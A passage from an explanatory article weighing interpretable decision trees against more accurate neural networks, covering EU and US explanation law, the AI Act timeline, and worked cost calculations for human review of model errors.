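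The slider also made accuracy look more attractive than it often is in practice. It ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate", which nobody would use. Respondents might have answered differently if the choice had been between 80% and 96% accuracy, or between 94.8% and 95.0%.

### What the law requires

American and European laws require reasons for some decisions but don't generally require a readable model. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders who refuse a loan to give specific reasons. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. As van der Veer and colleagues point out, the regulation's explicit mention of a right to an explanation is in a non-binding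 recital.

The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened the binding part. In February 2025, it ruled in the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Telling them how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving them a complex formula is not. A small tree with meaningful tests shows how different data would have changed the result.

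The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and describe known risks. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so a developer can't comply by supplying a readable model that is often wrong.

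A separate article gives people affected by many of these systems a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to Buijsman's view that an organisation should be able to explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the whole model.

The design and oversight duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys. A program that sorts pictures of clothes for a shop isn't high-risk, so the shop's choice between a tree and a network depends mostly on cost.

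### How many errors must a reviewer catch?

Suppose a tree labels 80% of images correctly and a network 96%, roughly as on Fashion-MNIST. In 10,000 images, the tree makes 2,000 errors and the network 400. If a person reviews only the tree's labels, they have to correct 1,600 of its errors, or 80%, to match the network's accuracy. They also have to correct one more error for every correct label they change by mistake.

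The review also costs money. Let $E$ be the cost of one error, $r$ the cost of reviewing one image, and $q$ the share of the tree's errors that the reviewer corrects, after subtracting any new mistakes. If the reviewer checks every image, the tree is cheaper when

$$10{,}000\,r + 2{,}000\,(1-q)\,E < 400\,E, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < (0.2\,q - 0.16)\,E .$$

The table shows the most that one review can cost before the network becomes the better choice.

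| Cost of one error | 80% of errors corrected | 90% corrected | All corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €0 | €0.02 | €0.04 |
| €10 | €0 | €0.20 | €0.40 |
| €1,000 | €0 | €20 | €40 |
| €100,000 | €0 | €2,000 | €4,000 |

More expensive errors justify more expensive reviews, but the reviewer still has to correct more than 80% of the errors. Reviewing only the images from the tree's weakest leaves would save money but wouldn't lower that percentage.

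A shop that loses €10 on each mislabelled garment and pays reviewers €20 an hour would spend about 3 cents on a five-second look at a picture, well below the limit of 20 cents for a reviewer who corrects 90% of errors. Spending a minute and a half reading the ten pixel tests on the tree's path would cost 50 cents, which is too much even if the reviewer corrects every error. The shop would therefore do better if its reviewers looked at the picture and ignored the path. They would need the original photographs, because relabelling the small grey thumbnails with the 83.5% accuracy of the untrained crowd workers would leave 1,650 errors.

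This comparison is still biased towards the tree, because the shop could also have someone review the network's labels. Reviewing would then cost the same for both models, and the tree would be the better choice only if fewer of its errors remained. For that to happen, reviewers would have to correct more than 90% of the tree's errors if they corrected half of the network's, and more than 98% if they corrected 90% of the network's. The tree's decision path would have to make errors much easier to spot, but in the survey by Wan and colleagues, people using a neural-backed tree found the misclassified image only slightly more often than by chance.

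The tree could also be the better choice without a reviewer if its errors did less damage, for example because people can contest them. It makes five times as many errors as the network, so each would have to do less than a fifth as much damage on average. Suppose a wrong decision costs €500 if it stands and €50 if the person successfully appeals, and that nobody can appeal against the network's decisions. Then about 89% of the people who get a wrong decision from the tree would have to appeal and win just to bring the total cost down to the network's. Many people never appeal, so the right to appeal is unlikely to make up for a gap this large on its own.

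A hidden shortcut could change the result more easily. Suppose the network might rely on a shortcut that would reduce its accuracy to 50% in use, while inspection has ruled out such a shortcut in the tree. If the probability that the network relies on it is $p$, the network's expected number of errors is $400 + 4{,}600\,p$, which exceeds the tree's 2,000 once $p$ is above about 35%. A practitioner with no data from the place where the model will be used might reasonably fear a risk that high. After a successful trial there, the risk would be much lower, and the network would be the better choice again.

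The size of the accuracy gap matters more than any of these factors. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the neural-backed tree makes 518 errors and its original network makes 503, so a reviewer only has to correct 15 errors, or 3% of the tree's total, to make up the difference. A tree of pixel tests makes about 6,950 errors on the same images, compared with 400 for a well-trained network. The reviewer would have to correct 94% of the tree's errors, which amounts to labelling most of the images by hand.
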